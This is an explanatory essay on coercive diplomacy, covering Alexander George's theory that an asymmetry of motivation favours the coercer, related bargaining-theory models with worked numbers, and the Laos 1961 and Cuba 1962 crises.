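# Asymmetry of motivation as a condition for successful coercive diplomacy

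## What coercive diplomacy is and what motivation means in it

Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats or limited force to persuade an opponent to stop or undo an action while the opponent could still fight on. The coercer makes the demand and the threat, and the target decides whether to comply. Governments like the strategy because it costs less than war, sheds little or no blood, and does less harm to later relations. But it has a poor record, even when the coercer is much stronger.

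Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, counted 37 attempts by Western states between 1990 and 2005 to use coercive diplomacy to stop military aggression, terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Five brought lasting success, despite overwhelming Western military superiority. The United States has done somewhat better against weak states since the Second World War. According to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, they resisted in half the crises in which Washington chose coercion, and half of those failures ended only in war. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of threats that demand a change in behaviour at 35 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of cases and Jakobsen counts only lasting success. But they all raise the question of why a weak state would defy a strong one that could ruin it.

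Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that the weaker side may care more about the outcome. George and Simons, in the 1994 edition of *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, call coercive diplomacy beguiling for this reason. Leaders of a powerful state think they can intimidate a weaker opponent at little risk, but the opponent has more at stake than they expected and refuses to comply. The leaders must then back down or escalate towards the war they had hoped to avoid.

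In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses a bargaining model built on reputation, rather than motivation, to explain why threats against much weaker states fail. The two explanations overlap, since a government that fears a reputation for giving in has more at stake in the dispute.

### Where the idea came from

George worked out his answer with David Hall and William Simons in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971), which compared three American attempts: in Laos in 1961, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and against North Vietnam in early 1965. They were arguing against a lesson that some officials had taken from Cuba, that an opponent will back down before superior American forces if the president shows enough nerve. President Kennedy himself had cautioned against generalising from Cuba. President Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam, which may have owed something to that lesson, then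 did not make Hanoi back down. George, Hall and Simons concluded that coercive diplomacy works only under special conditions, one of which is an asymmetry of motivation in the coercer's favour. They credited Stephen Maxwell and Robert Jervis with stressing the importance of relative motivation shortly before them.

The book went out of print in the late 1970s. George's *Forceful Persuasion*, a short preview of a new study, appeared in 1991, and the second edition of the original book followed in 1994. Both examine seven cases. The second edition adds four to the original three: American pressure on Japan before Pearl Harbor, on the Sandinista government of Nicaragua, on Libya in the 1980s and on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait. In all seven cases the coercer was the United States, alone or at the head of a coalition. That is a limitation for a theory about which side cares more, because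 a distant superpower will often have less at stake than a government whose own territory or survival is in question.

### Neighbouring strategies

According to George and Simons, coercive diplomacy works by persuasion. The coercer backs its demand with a threat of punishment that the target finds believable and painful enough to make compliance the better choice. It may also offer inducements (benefits for complying) and seek a compromise. If it uses force, it uses just enough to show that it is willing to do more. In April 1961, for instance, Kennedy ordered the American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms, a tiny military step that had its effect by suggesting what might follow.

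Deterrence, unlike coercive diplomacy, aims at an action that the opponent has not yet begun. A warning to Iraq not to invade Kuwait would have been deterrence, whereas the demand that it withdraw after invading was coercive diplomacy. Some demands fit both definitions. *When Is Coercion Successful?* (Bratton 2005) discusses the order "don't go further", which requires an army both to halt its present advance and to refrain from a future one. George and colleagues admitted that Kennedy's demand over Laos, that the Communist forces halt where they stood, could also be called deterrence. They reserved the word "deterrence" for actions not yet started, mainly because readers already understood it that way.

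Blackmail is George's term for using threats offensively, to make a victim give up something it holds. The 1971 book compares it to a robber's getting his victim to hand over money peacefully.

The strategist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "compellence" in the 1960s. It covers both the robber's demand and the demand on Iraq, since both are meant to make someone act. George avoided the term because it does not distinguish defensive from offensive threats, and because it suggests that the coercer relies almost entirely on threats. That leaves little room for concessions, which he thought often decide the outcome.

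Coercive diplomacy ends when full-scale force leaves the target no choice about whether to comply. Jakobsen illustrates this boundary with the Afghan war of 2001. The United States first demanded under threat that the Taliban government surrender the leaders of al-Qaeda. It then bombed key military installations, but spared the Taliban's front lines and withheld direct military support from their Afghan enemies. Jakobsen counts both steps as coercive diplomacy, which failed when Washington gave up on compliance and set out to defeat the regime. Under Jakobsen's test, the target must decide to comply while it can still organise resistance, regardless of how many bombs have been dropped.

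Scholars who draw this boundary in different places reach opposite verdicts on the same events. Bratton reports that one scholar counts the 1991 Gulf War as a failure of coercion, because threats did not get Iraq out of Kuwait, while another counts it as a success for coercive air power, because the coalition never had to occupy Iraq. Any success rate for coercion depends heavily on where scholars draw the boundary.

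### What the coercer asks for, and how

The coercing state can make three types of demand. In Type A, it asks the target to stop short of its goal, as Kennedy did in Laos. In Type B, it asks the target to undo what it has done, as when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. In Type C, it demands a change in the target's government, as the Reagan administration did in Nicaragua. The 1971 book had only the first two types, and the third came from Bruce Jentleson's study of Nicaragua. George and Simons place Type C at the outer limit of the strategy because a demand for a new government is hard to call defensive. They expect compliance to become harder to obtain as the demand grows.

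The wording of a demand is a poor guide to how much the target must give up. In 1965 Johnson asked North Vietnam to stop assisting the Viet Cong, the insurgents in the South, and the 1994 edition accordingly classifies the case as Type A. George and colleagues had earlier interpreted the same demand as, in effect, telling Hanoi to reverse its success and abandon a victory that was nearly won. They argue that the target's perception of the demand is what matters, and that the coercer may badly misjudge it.

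George also distinguished four variants of the strategy by the way in which the coercer applies pressure. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, sets them out compactly:

- An ultimatum combines a specific demand, a time limit and a potent, credible threat of punishment. In late November 1990 the United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait.
- A tacit ultimatum leaves one or more of these elements implicit. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941 it named no date, but Japan's dependence on American oil created the urgency.
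- In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercer threatens to raise the pressure step by step instead of threatening one decisive blow. The successive rounds of sanctions on Iraq before the ultimatum came close to this.
- With try-and-see, the coercer makes a demand without an explicit threat or deadline, takes one step and waits for the reaction. The Clinton administration began this way in Bosnia in 1993.

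"Strong" and "weak" describe the form of the pressure, not the amount of force. Kennedy's order about the uniforms was part of a strong variant because he combined it with a believable threat of intervention and some sense of urgency. Johnson bombed North Vietnam, but George and colleagues class his effort as weak because he set no deadline and never explicitly threatened increasing punishment. A government may have good reasons to prefer a weaker form, since the target of an ultimatum may think it is a bluff, find submission too humiliating, or start the war itself. The target may also accept just enough of the demand to undermine the threat.

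### Motivation

For George and Simons, motivation consists of what a side believes it has at stake in the dispute, how important it considers those interests, and what losses and risks it is willing to accept for them. North Vietnam in 1965 illustrates all three. Its leaders believed the unification of the country was at stake, a goal they had pursued for many years and ranked above others. They were willing to expose their new industries to American bombing for it, though some of Johnson's advisers had assumed they would not be.

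An asymmetry of motivation is a difference in how motivated the two sides are. It helps the coercer when the target believes that the coercer cares more, and the coercer can widen or narrow the gap through its choice of demand.

Motivation is easily confused with four related ideas, of which interests are the closest. George himself sometimes wrote "asymmetry of interests" when he could have written "asymmetry of motivation". But an outsider can estimate a state's interests from its geography, trade and alliances, whereas motivation depends on what its leaders believe. The two can therefore differ, as when George and colleagues judged that the Johnson administration was strongly motivated to avoid defeat in South Vietnam although no vital American interest was at stake there.

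Resolve is the willingness to keep accepting losses for an aim. It depends partly on the stakes, but also on the character of the leaders and the politics around them, so two governments with equal stakes may differ in how long they hold out. The third component of George's definition already includes much of what other writers mean by resolve, so the distinction is not exact.

Military power determines how much damage a state can do and absorb, but not how much loss it will accept for a particular goal. George and colleagues point to guerrilla war as the clearest example of this difference, where a weak but highly motivated side tries to wear out a stronger opponent that will lose interest once its losses seem too high for what it stands to gain.

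A threat is credible if the target believes the coercer will carry it out. Bratton distinguishes credibility from persuasiveness, which is the severity of the threatened harm. For example, a threat of nuclear attack in a trade dispute would be very persuasive but hardly credible. Threats are easier to believe when the coercer visibly cares about the issue, but even a fully credible threat can fail if the target would rather suffer the punishment than comply.

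Motivation is harder to measure than to define. The 1971 book holds that the only reliable measure of how a government rates its stakes is what it is prepared to lose or risk. Used alone, that measure makes the theory circular, because it explains the target's resistance by its high motivation and infers that motivation from the resistance. George and Simons saw the same circularity in explanations that blame a failure on a threat that was "not potent enough". Their remedy is to use evidence about how both governments reached their decisions, but such evidence is often scarce, especially for the target.

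### Must the coercer be the defender?

George confined coercive diplomacy to defending the status quo. The political scientist Jack Levy rejects this restriction. He argues that the parties to a dispute will seldom agree on who is defending and who is attacking, and that "offensive" and "defensive" carry moral judgments an analyst does not need. More importantly, he thinks the conditions George identified also apply to aggressors.

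His example is Hitler's diplomacy between the Rhineland crisis of 1936 and the invasion of Poland in 1939, which was skilful by George's own criteria. Hitler made a series of specific demands, each backed by a tacit or explicit ultimatum and limited enough to give Britain and France little reason to fight. He understood the domestic constraints on their leaders and assured them that he would want no more territory in Europe. At Munich he compromised when Britain threatened war over the rest of Czechoslovakia.

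Levy nevertheless expects offensive demands to succeed less often, and he bases this on motivation. A coercer that seeks a gain will presumably care somewhat less than one that is trying to prevent a loss. He gives this point limited weight, since a government with little motivation would not have made the threat. The larger effect is on the target, which now faces the loss of something it has and will resist harder than if it were merely forgoing a gain. Legitimacy also shifts to the target, because international law favours the defender, so an aggressor can count on less support abroad and perhaps at home. Levy applies the same reasoning to Type C demands, which he still counts as coercive diplomacy but considers less likely to work.

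This is a deduction from George's conditions. Hitler's run of successes cannot confirm it and, if anything, needs explaining. Part of the explanation may be that Czechoslovakia stood to lose the territory, while the powers whose resistance Hitler had to fear, Britain and France, had less at stake in each demand.

The psychology behind Levy's argument comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of equal size, and take greater risks to avoid a loss. The reference point can differ from the status quo. A government that has recently lost a province usually still regards it as its own, and sees any attempt to stop it from retaking the province as a further loss. On this reasoning, a coercer that defends the status quo can face as much resistance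 as an aggressor would. This will happen most often with Type B demands, which require the target to give back something it already holds.

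## Why the side that cares more should have the advantage

George starts his argument that motivation is important with a simple account of how a target decides, which he called the abstract model of coercive diplomacy. A target facing a demand weighs the losses and risks of refusing against what it expects to gain by carrying on, and complies if the losses and risks seem greater. The model assumes that the target is rational, meaning that it notices the relevant information and evaluates it correctly.

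A government that wants to use the model has to fill in what George and Simons call four "empty boxes". It first decides what to demand. It then decides whether to put the target under time pressure, by setting a deadline or by putting forces on alert while hinting that time is short. Next it chooses a punishment to threaten and a way to make the threat believable. Both words and military moves convey the threat, and careless moves can undercut the words. Finally, it decides whether to offer an inducement, which can range from a face-saving gesture to concessions that settle the whole dispute. The target must believe the offer as well as the threat. The government can revise any of these choices during the crisis, for instance by softening the demand or by adding an inducement if it began with only a threat.

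### How the demand changes both sides' motivation

Of the four choices, the demand has the most direct effect on motivation. The more the coercer asks for, the more the target stands to lose and the harder it will resist. Sechser illustrates this in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* with the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. To protect Leningrad from a German attack, Stalin asked the Finns for a naval base at Hankö, a new border in Karelia and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. Each addition gave Finland more reason to resist, and Stalin hardly moved from his original list. The Finns were motivated enough to refuse, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland lost the war and gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded.

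Haun (2010) argues in *On Death Ground* that weak states will resist most strongly when they think their survival is at stake. He considers demands for policy change or for territory outside the homeland less dangerous to a target than demands for homeland territory or a new regime. But even a small concession can threaten a government if its domestic rivals take it as a sign of weakness.

George and Simons add that an ambitious demand can weaken the coercer's own motivation. A government can want something without being willing to fight for it. If the coercer starts with a demand that protects a vital interest and then adds aims that go beyond its vital interests, the additions matter comparatively little to it. But they may touch the target's vital interests, and so make the whole demand much harder to enforce. The coercer is then less willing to fight for the expanded demand than for the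 original one.

### A worked example

A small formula makes this reasoning easier to follow. It is a simplification for illustration, and George himself offered no such formula. Suppose that the target puts everything on one scale of value and complies when

V < (p − a)H + B

V is what the target would lose by complying, including any humiliation or political damage at home. H is the harm the coercer threatens. The target believes it will suffer this harm with probability p if it refuses and with probability a even if it complies. B is the value of the inducement.

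A target that refuses expects harm of pH, while one that complies loses V, gains B and still expects harm of aH. Complying is therefore better when V + aH − B is smaller than pH, which rearranges into the condition above. The table shows four cases with H = 100.

| V | p | a | B | (p − a)H + B | The target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 | complies |
| 70 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 | refuses |
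| 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 20 | refuses |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25 | 45 | complies |

The first two cases differ only in how much the target cares, and this changes its response from acceptance to refusal. In the third case, the threat is as believable as before, but the target now expects that it may suffer even if it gives in, a problem that later dominated American dealings with Libya. In the fourth case, an inducement of 25 makes up for this loss of trust.

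A coercer facing the target with V = 70 could offer an inducement worth more than 20, or convince the target that the chance of punishment after refusal is above 0.8. A better assurance alone would not be enough, since the right-hand side reaches only 60 even with a = 0. The coercer could also threaten more than 140 units of harm, but a more destructive threat is usually harder to believe. If tripling H to 300 lowers p to 0.2, the right-hand side drops from 50 to 30, leaving the coercer worse off.

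The coercer's motivation affects p. Suppose that, once the target has refused, the coercer carries out its threat only if its stake, multiplied by the chance that force will succeed, exceeds the cost of using force. With a cost of 20 and an even chance of success, it will act only if its stake is above 40. The target cannot observe the stake directly and has to estimate it. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the stake is above 40, and that an attack would certainly do the threatened harm, then p is 0.6. If new information raises its estimate to 90 per cent, the right-hand side of the formula rises from 50 to 80 and the target complies even at V = 70.

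The target compares V with the harm it expects, and the coercer compares its own stake with its own costs, so neither compares its stake with the other's. However much the coercer cares, it will fail if V is 95, because even certain punishment brings the right-hand side only to 90. A coercer with a small stake can succeed if its costs of punishing the target are close to zero, since the target will then expect the punishment to come. A powerful state can therefore sometimes prevail over an opponent that cares more. This is consistent with George and Simons, who consider an asymmetry of motivation favourable to success but do not claim that it is strictly necessary or sufficient.

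The formula leaves out a lot, most obviously time. A target that expects punishment only in the distant future can stall, which is why George thought urgency so important. The formula also treats a loss and an equal gain as cancelling out, but experiments on loss aversion suggest that people weigh losses more heavily. And it assumes that leaders calculate accurately, which real leaders do not. George told policymakers to stop assuming a rational opponent and instead work out how the particular leaders they face think, what they believe and what political pressures they are under.

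### The same idea in bargaining theory

The formula also leaves out the possibility that a target that refuses will lose the disputed item anyway, as Finland did. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) allowed for this by treating war as a lottery that both sides pay to enter. In its example, two states bargain over 100 dollars. Either can start a war that costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 30 dollars to each, so both would prefer any peaceful split that leaves each with more than 30.

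Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what a state would gain by winning. If two states have little to win from each other, the cost term is large even if neither expects much damage. A target that cares more about the disputed item will therefore concede less of it to avoid war. Suppose a target has an even chance of winning and war would cost it the equivalent of 20 per cent of the item's value. It would give up as much as 70 per cent of the item rather than fight. If it valued the item twice as highly, the same losses would amount to only 10 per cent of the item's value, and it would give up no more than 60 per cent.

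In Sechser's version of this model, a refusal leads straight to war, and the coercer's willingness to fight is never in question. This simplifies the math, but the outcomes of George's historical cases often depended on whether the coercer was willing to fight. Haun notes that a threat is credible only if the coercer has both the capability to carry it out and the will to accept the consequences. President Clinton undermined the second condition in early 1999 by publicly ruling out a ground invasion of Kosovo.

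### Creating an asymmetry

George and Simons observe that the nature of some disputes more or less fixes the relative motivation of the two sides, while in others the coercer can create an asymmetry in its own favour. It can demand only what is essential to its own vital interests and leave the target's vital interests alone. In the formula, this lowers V and makes it easier for the target to believe that the coercer will act. The coercer can also offer an inducement that reduces the target's motivation to resist. Kennedy used both methods in Laos and Cuba. In Cuba, he demanded the removal of the missiles but not of Fidel Castro, and offered concessions in return. George and Simons doubt that his threats can explain the outcome without the concessions.

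Neither method is always available. Some things are vital to both sides, and a coercer that insists on one of them will meet strong resistance however narrowly it frames the demand. Inducements can also weaken the threat, because the target may take an early offer as a sign that the coercer would settle for less. In the missile crisis, Kennedy put off discussing concessions until he had impressed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with his resolve.

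Moderation also means that the coercer gets less. In Sechser's model, the coercer does not know whether its target is "tough" or "weak". A tough target is less afraid of the harm it would suffer in a war. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning, and that fighting does harm equal to 10 per cent of the item's value to a tough target, 30 per cent to a weak one and 20 per cent to the coercer. A tough target will then give up 60 per cent of the item to avoid war, and a weak one 80. If the coercer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the target is tough, it does best to demand 80. It will get 65 per cent on average, better than the certain 60, but it runs a 30 per cent risk of war. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, demanding 80 would bring it only 55 on average, so it demands 60, which even a tough target accepts.

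Sechser therefore concludes that threats should succeed more often against targets the coercer believes to be resolute, because the coercer asks them for less. This seems to contradict George, but the two claims are compatible. George's claim is that a more motivated target is more likely to refuse any given demand, while Sechser is describing how coercers choose their demands in the first place. If coercers choose well, they will demand less of highly motivated targets, and a simple count of successes and failures may miss the effect of motivation altogether.

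Both methods work only if the target notices, because V, p and a are all judgments made by the target's leaders, which the coercer can influence but not control. The air assault of January 1991 proved that the first Bush administration was strongly motivated to get Iraq out of Kuwait. But Saddam Hussein apparently believed that Arab politics and Islamic fervour would break up the coalition against him and force the Western governments to negotiate. Because he did not perceive the asymmetry, it could not influence his decision. Coercers make a similar mistake when they know little about an opponent and assume it shares their values. George and Simons call this mirror imaging, and it leads a government to underestimate how much its opponent is willing to suffer.

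### Does the explanation go in a circle?

Inferring motivation from the outcome makes the theory circular. A target's refusal shows only that V was greater than (p − a)H + B. Strong motivation would explain the refusal, but so would a threat the target did not believe, a punishment it did not fear, an inducement that was too small or an expectation of being punished anyway.

Historians can distinguish these possibilities by using George's remedy, evidence about how both governments reached their decisions. Minutes of a cabinet meeting held before the deadline, for example, might show whether the ministers expected an attack and what they thought they would lose by giving in. Such records make the theory refutable, because a historian could find that a target was highly motivated but complied anyway, or that it cared little but refused because it thought the threat was a bluff.

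George and Simons had no such record for Saddam Hussein's rejection of the 1990 ultimatum and could only say that he probably found acceptance humiliating and politically damaging. The historians who assessed motivation in the seven cases also knew how each crisis had ended, and hindsight makes it easy to find strong motivation on the side that held out.

Comparing how the same government responds to different demands can help test whether motivation matters, because its leaders and their general character stay roughly constant. In 1961 North Vietnam could accommodate Kennedy's modest aims in Laos without endangering its main goal of unification. In 1965 the Americans asked it to give up that goal, and it refused. Historians knew of Hanoi's commitment to unification from evidence other than its 1965 response, so the explanation is not circular. But the comparison is far from a controlled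 experiment, because the two crises also differed in what the United States offered and in how much the Soviet Union and China encouraged a compromise.

George thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict outcomes with the abstract model. He wrote that one would have to measure the size of the demand, the strength of the opponent's motivation to refuse, and how forceful the threat seemed to the opponent. One would also have to specify how these must relate for coercion to succeed.

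### Motivation that the other side cannot see

The other objection comes from bargaining theory. If motivation decides the outcome, each side has a reason to exaggerate its own and little reason to believe what the other says.

Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war, given that some peaceful settlement would leave both of them better off. One of his two answers is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If a coercer demanded less whenever its target claimed to care deeply, every target would make that claim, and the coercer would learn nothing from it. Targets face the same difficulty in judging a coercer's threats.

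Fearon's main illustration is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Governments may also hide strong motivation. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back off.

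Fearon argues that an informative signal must be costly in a way that might deter a less resolved government from sending it. A later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), distinguishes two ways of doing this. A government can sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that its leaders would suffer politically for failing to honour.

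Sunk costs are evidence to the target that the coercer cares, because a government with little at stake would probably have kept its money. They do not change what the coercer will want to do later, since the money is already spent. Tied hands do change that later decision. In the example above, a coercer with a stake of 30 would not carry out its threat, because an even chance of gaining 30 is worth only 15 and force costs 20. But if its leader has made a public promise and would suffer a political loss of 10 by breaking it, using force at a net loss of 5 becomes the better choice. In practice, one action often does both. Slantchev points out that military moves do, and criticises earlier scholars for dismissing mobilisation as a signal because they saw only that it sinks costs. The general idea has some experimental support. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested Fearon's two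 kinds of signal and two of Quek's own, and found that each can improve credibility when the costs are high.

Kennedy's order to the advisers in Laos to put on uniforms looks puzzling in this light, since it required almost no sacrifice. If it was informative, the reason must be that the United States would have found it more embarrassing to abandon men who were openly its soldiers, which would make the order a small case of tying hands.

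Targets send costly signals too, and the most costly is to refuse and fight. Sechser shows why a weak target might do this when it expects further demands. In the example with tough and weak targets, a weak target would give up 80 per cent of the item if this were its only dispute. If it expects another dispute that matters half as much to it today as the current one, it will refuse any demand above 70 per cent. By fighting, it can pass for tough and face a smaller demand next time. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the target cared more about the issue than it did.

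Costly signals can increase the risk of war. Actions that bring war closer are informative because a government with little resolve would be afraid to take them. Fearon concludes that a rational government may deliberately run a real risk of war to show that it will fight unless it gets a good deal. A government that cares more has an advantage because it is willing to send signals that a less committed one would avoid. But these signals also lead to some wars that neither side wanted.

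Governments may also rarely be willing to tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises and other evidence that they avoid it, preferring flexible commitments that leave them free to stay out of the wrong war. If Reiter is right, targets will often have to judge a coercer's motivation from its visible interests. That helps a coercer whose stake is obvious, such as a state that objects to nuclear missiles near its own coast. A distant power that says it cares about a small country on another continent will find it harder to convince anyone.

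## Laos, Cuba and Vietnam: the cases the condition came from

The three crises in the 1971 book had little in common except that Washington tried the same strategy in each. Laos was a small landlocked kingdom in a civil war, Cuba brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war, and in Vietnam the United States was trying to rescue an ally that was losing to insurgents. George and Simons accept that each case is unique in important respects. But they group the cases together as attempts at coercive diplomacy and look for differences that could explain why some worked and others did not.

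George later called this method structured, focused comparison. It is structured because the researcher asks the same general questions about every case, and focused because those questions cover only the parts of the history that bear on the theory. For coercive diplomacy, the researcher asks what the coercer demanded, what each side had at stake, how urgent the matter seemed, what the coercer threatened and offered, and how the crisis ended.

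The 1971 study was a forerunner of the method. According to Levy, the first published description of it came in 1974, in a book on deterrence that George wrote with Richard Smoke. In the earlier study each author wrote up one crisis, and Simons's chapter on Vietnam had a different focus from the other two. George then made the comparison himself in a closing chapter, which lists eight conditions that favour success:

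- strong American motivation
- an asymmetry of motivation that favours the United States
- clear American objectives
- a sense of urgency about achieving them
- enough political support at home
- usable military options
- the opponent's fear of unacceptable escalation
- clear terms of settlement

George and colleagues found all eight conditions for successful coercive diplomacy in Laos and Cuba. In Vietnam they found only strong motivation and usable military options. They considered asymmetry of motivation, urgency and fear of escalation the most important conditions.

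George derived these conditions from the same crises, and partly from Korea in 1950 and the Chinese shelling of the island of Quemoy in 1958, so their good fit with the cases is not an independent test. Six of the eight conditions were present in both successes and absent from the failure, so the pattern alone cannot show which of them mattered. An appendix to the 1971 book acknowledges several of these limits. George recorded each condition only as present or absent, could not assign weights to them, and often had to reconstruct the opponent's reasoning after the event. Levy points out that the study also includes only crises in which leaders chose to try coercive diplomacy. George may therefore have underestimated the importance of whatever led them to choose it, which the comparison leaves out. Support for the theory has to come mainly from the details of each crisis.

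### Laos, 1961–62

The Eisenhower administration had tried to turn Laos into a firmly anti-Communist state. Between 1955 and 1960 it spent $300 million there, or $150 per inhabitant, more per head than it gave any other country. In December 1960 General Phoumi Nosavan, whom Washington supported, drove the neutralist prime minister, Souvanna Phouma, out of the capital. Neutralist troops had by then allied with the Pathet Lao, the Laotian Communist movement, which depended heavily on North Vietnam. A Soviet airlift supplied both groups, and they had taken the initiative by the time Kennedy became president in January 1961.

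Kennedy lowered the American aim in Laos. Eisenhower had believed that if the United States used force there, it should undo all the Communist gains. In his first week in office, Kennedy supported a British plan for a ceasefire that would leave the Communists holding the territory they had won. He also said publicly that he wanted an independent Laos that neither side dominated.

He made this offer before making any serious threat, and at first it may have encouraged the other side. Moscow, Peking and Hanoi denounced a February plan under which three neutral Asian countries would guarantee Laotian independence. Diplomats generally took the plan as a sign of American weakness. In early March the Pathet Lao and the neutralists attacked, and on 9 March they captured the road junction between the country's two main cities.

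Laos itself mattered little to Washington. Kennedy feared for neighbouring Thailand and South Vietnam, and for American prestige, which his predecessor had tied closely to the future of Laos. He told two visitors that the United States would not accept "any visible humiliation over Laos". But he had few forces to spare. The army had eleven divisions ready for combat, and he was appalled to learn that sending 10,000 men to Southeast Asia would use up most of the strategic reserve. His military chiefs advised against sending fewer than 60,000 soldiers, and by late April they had raised the figure to 140,000. They also wanted permission to use nuclear weapons if necessary. Britain and France refused to help, and congressional leaders of both parties opposed sending troops.

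After the March offensive, Kennedy still sought a neutral Laos but insisted that the fighting stop before talks began. He remembered that the French had negotiated over Indochina in 1954 while they were losing on the battlefield. On 22 March American forces began to move in the region, and the next day he presented the crisis to the public on television. He set no deadline and would not reveal how far the Pathet Lao could advance before he intervened. The advance itself created the urgency, because each further success brought the Pathet Lao closer to the point at which he would intervene.

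Soviet leaders took the warning seriously, but they could not immediately persuade the Pathet Lao and the North Vietnamese to stop. In mid-April, the invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles collapsed at the Bay of Pigs, which gave Kennedy another reason to show resolve. On 19 April he sent some 300 military advisers, who had been posing as civilians, into the combat zones in uniform. Within days, Peking and Hanoi agreed to negotiate.

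The main inducement was the neutral settlement. Kennedy was willing to let the Pathet Lao join a coalition government and to accept Souvanna as prime minister, although many American officials still regarded him as a Communist. He also offered to withdraw the American military mission and to channel aid through an international body if the Communist governments did the same. A ceasefire took hold in May 1961. The Geneva talks lasted more than a year. When the Pathet Lao broke the ceasefire in 1962, Kennedy sent troops to Thailand. That July, fourteen governments signed an agreement on the neutrality of Laos.

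North Vietnam could accept a ceasefire in Laos because it had higher priorities. American officials thought that Hanoi had wanted to dominate Laos for fifteen years, but that it would not accept a setback in South Vietnam or political dependence on China to do so. A large American intervention could have led to both. Hanoi gave up very little by agreeing to a ceasefire, since the Pathet Lao would keep the territory it had won and Kennedy was clearly reducing the American commitment. The Soviet Union had no interest in Laos that was worth a confrontation with the United States, and China was suffering from the economic disaster of the Great Leap Forward.

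The United States probably did not care more about Laos than North Vietnam did. George and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of motivation at first favoured the Communists, and that Kennedy neutralised this advantage by asking for less. They also doubt that he would have sent troops if the other side had rejected the ceasefire, and think his threat may have been largely a bluff. Laos is therefore better evidence that a modest demand helps coercion succeed than that a coercer's strong motivation does.

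Laos was a less complete success than its classification suggests. North Vietnam left troops there after the agreement and kept using the country as a route to the South. George and Simons count Laos as a clear success because Kennedy obtained the ceasefire and negotiations he asked for. Jakobsen counts only lasting success, so he would have reason to disagree.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered from a reconnaissance flight that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and a small group of advisers spent six days deciding what to do before they told the public. They struggled to choose among air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade until Kennedy settled on a goal. He decided to demand only the removal of the missiles, leaving Castro in power and Soviet influence in Cuba untouched.

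This demand gave Kennedy an advantage in motivation. To the Americans, the missiles were a nuclear threat close to their coast, and Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow not to send them. Khrushchev had much to gain from the missiles, but he could remove them without giving up a vital Soviet interest. However, he did not yet believe Kennedy was determined. Kennedy therefore put off all discussion of concessions until he had corrected this impression, reversing the order he had followed in Laos. George and Simons speculate that he had learned from Laos, where his early offer had seemed to embolden the Communists.

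Kennedy's advisers briefly considered a private ultimatum but rejected it because Khrushchev might think it was a bluff or use the warning to seize the initiative. The blockade, which Kennedy announced on 22 October, let him act forcefully without immediately attacking anyone. It could keep more weapons out of Cuba but could not remove the missiles already there.

For several days the need to avoid an accidental war weakened the pressure on Khrushchev. Kennedy introduced the blockade in small steps so that he could keep control of events and give the Soviet government time to think. Khrushchev used the time to speed up work on the missile sites. Kennedy wanted the missiles gone before they were ready to fire, so the faster construction increased his sense of urgency. George argues that Khrushchev would have done better to suspend the work. With no deadline approaching, Kennedy would have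 found it hard to justify an attack, and Khrushchev could have bargained at length for larger concessions.

The crisis peaked on Saturday 27 October, when Khrushchev toughened his terms and Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy feared he was running out of time to end the crisis without war. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States needed an answer the next day. American forces were already assembling in the southern states, which made the threat of an air strike or invasion credible. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles.

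Kennedy had also judged his opponent well. Some of his advisers had studied Soviet behaviour and knew that the old Bolsheviks approved of retreating from overwhelming danger. This helped persuade Kennedy that Khrushchev could back down once he understood the risk.

Kennedy offered two concessions. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba, an exchange Khrushchev had suggested. Robert Kennedy also privately told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret.

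The secrecy affected how people understood the crisis for years afterwards. In its closing comparison, the 1971 book mentions only the promise not to invade. But George had already concluded that Kennedy was willing to make substantial concessions, and Levy credits him as one of the first analysts to do so. Documents released later support that interpretation. In recordings of the 27 October meetings, Kennedy is more willing than most of his advisers to trade the missiles in Turkey. He told only a handful of them about the private offer, including Robert McNamara, Dean Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, who advised Lyndon Johnson on Vietnam in 1965. Johnson, who was vice-president during the crisis, was apparently not told.

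These discoveries make it harder to treat Cuba as a contest of nerve that the more determined side won. Khrushchev was responding to a larger inducement (B in the previous section's formula) than the public knew about, as well as to a credible threat. The discoveries do not show that the concessions would have worked alone. George approved of Kennedy's decision to start with coercion, and Levy takes him to imply that diplomacy without threats would have been more likely to end in risky military action. Historians cannot settle this from the record, because Kennedy never tried to make the trade without the blockade.

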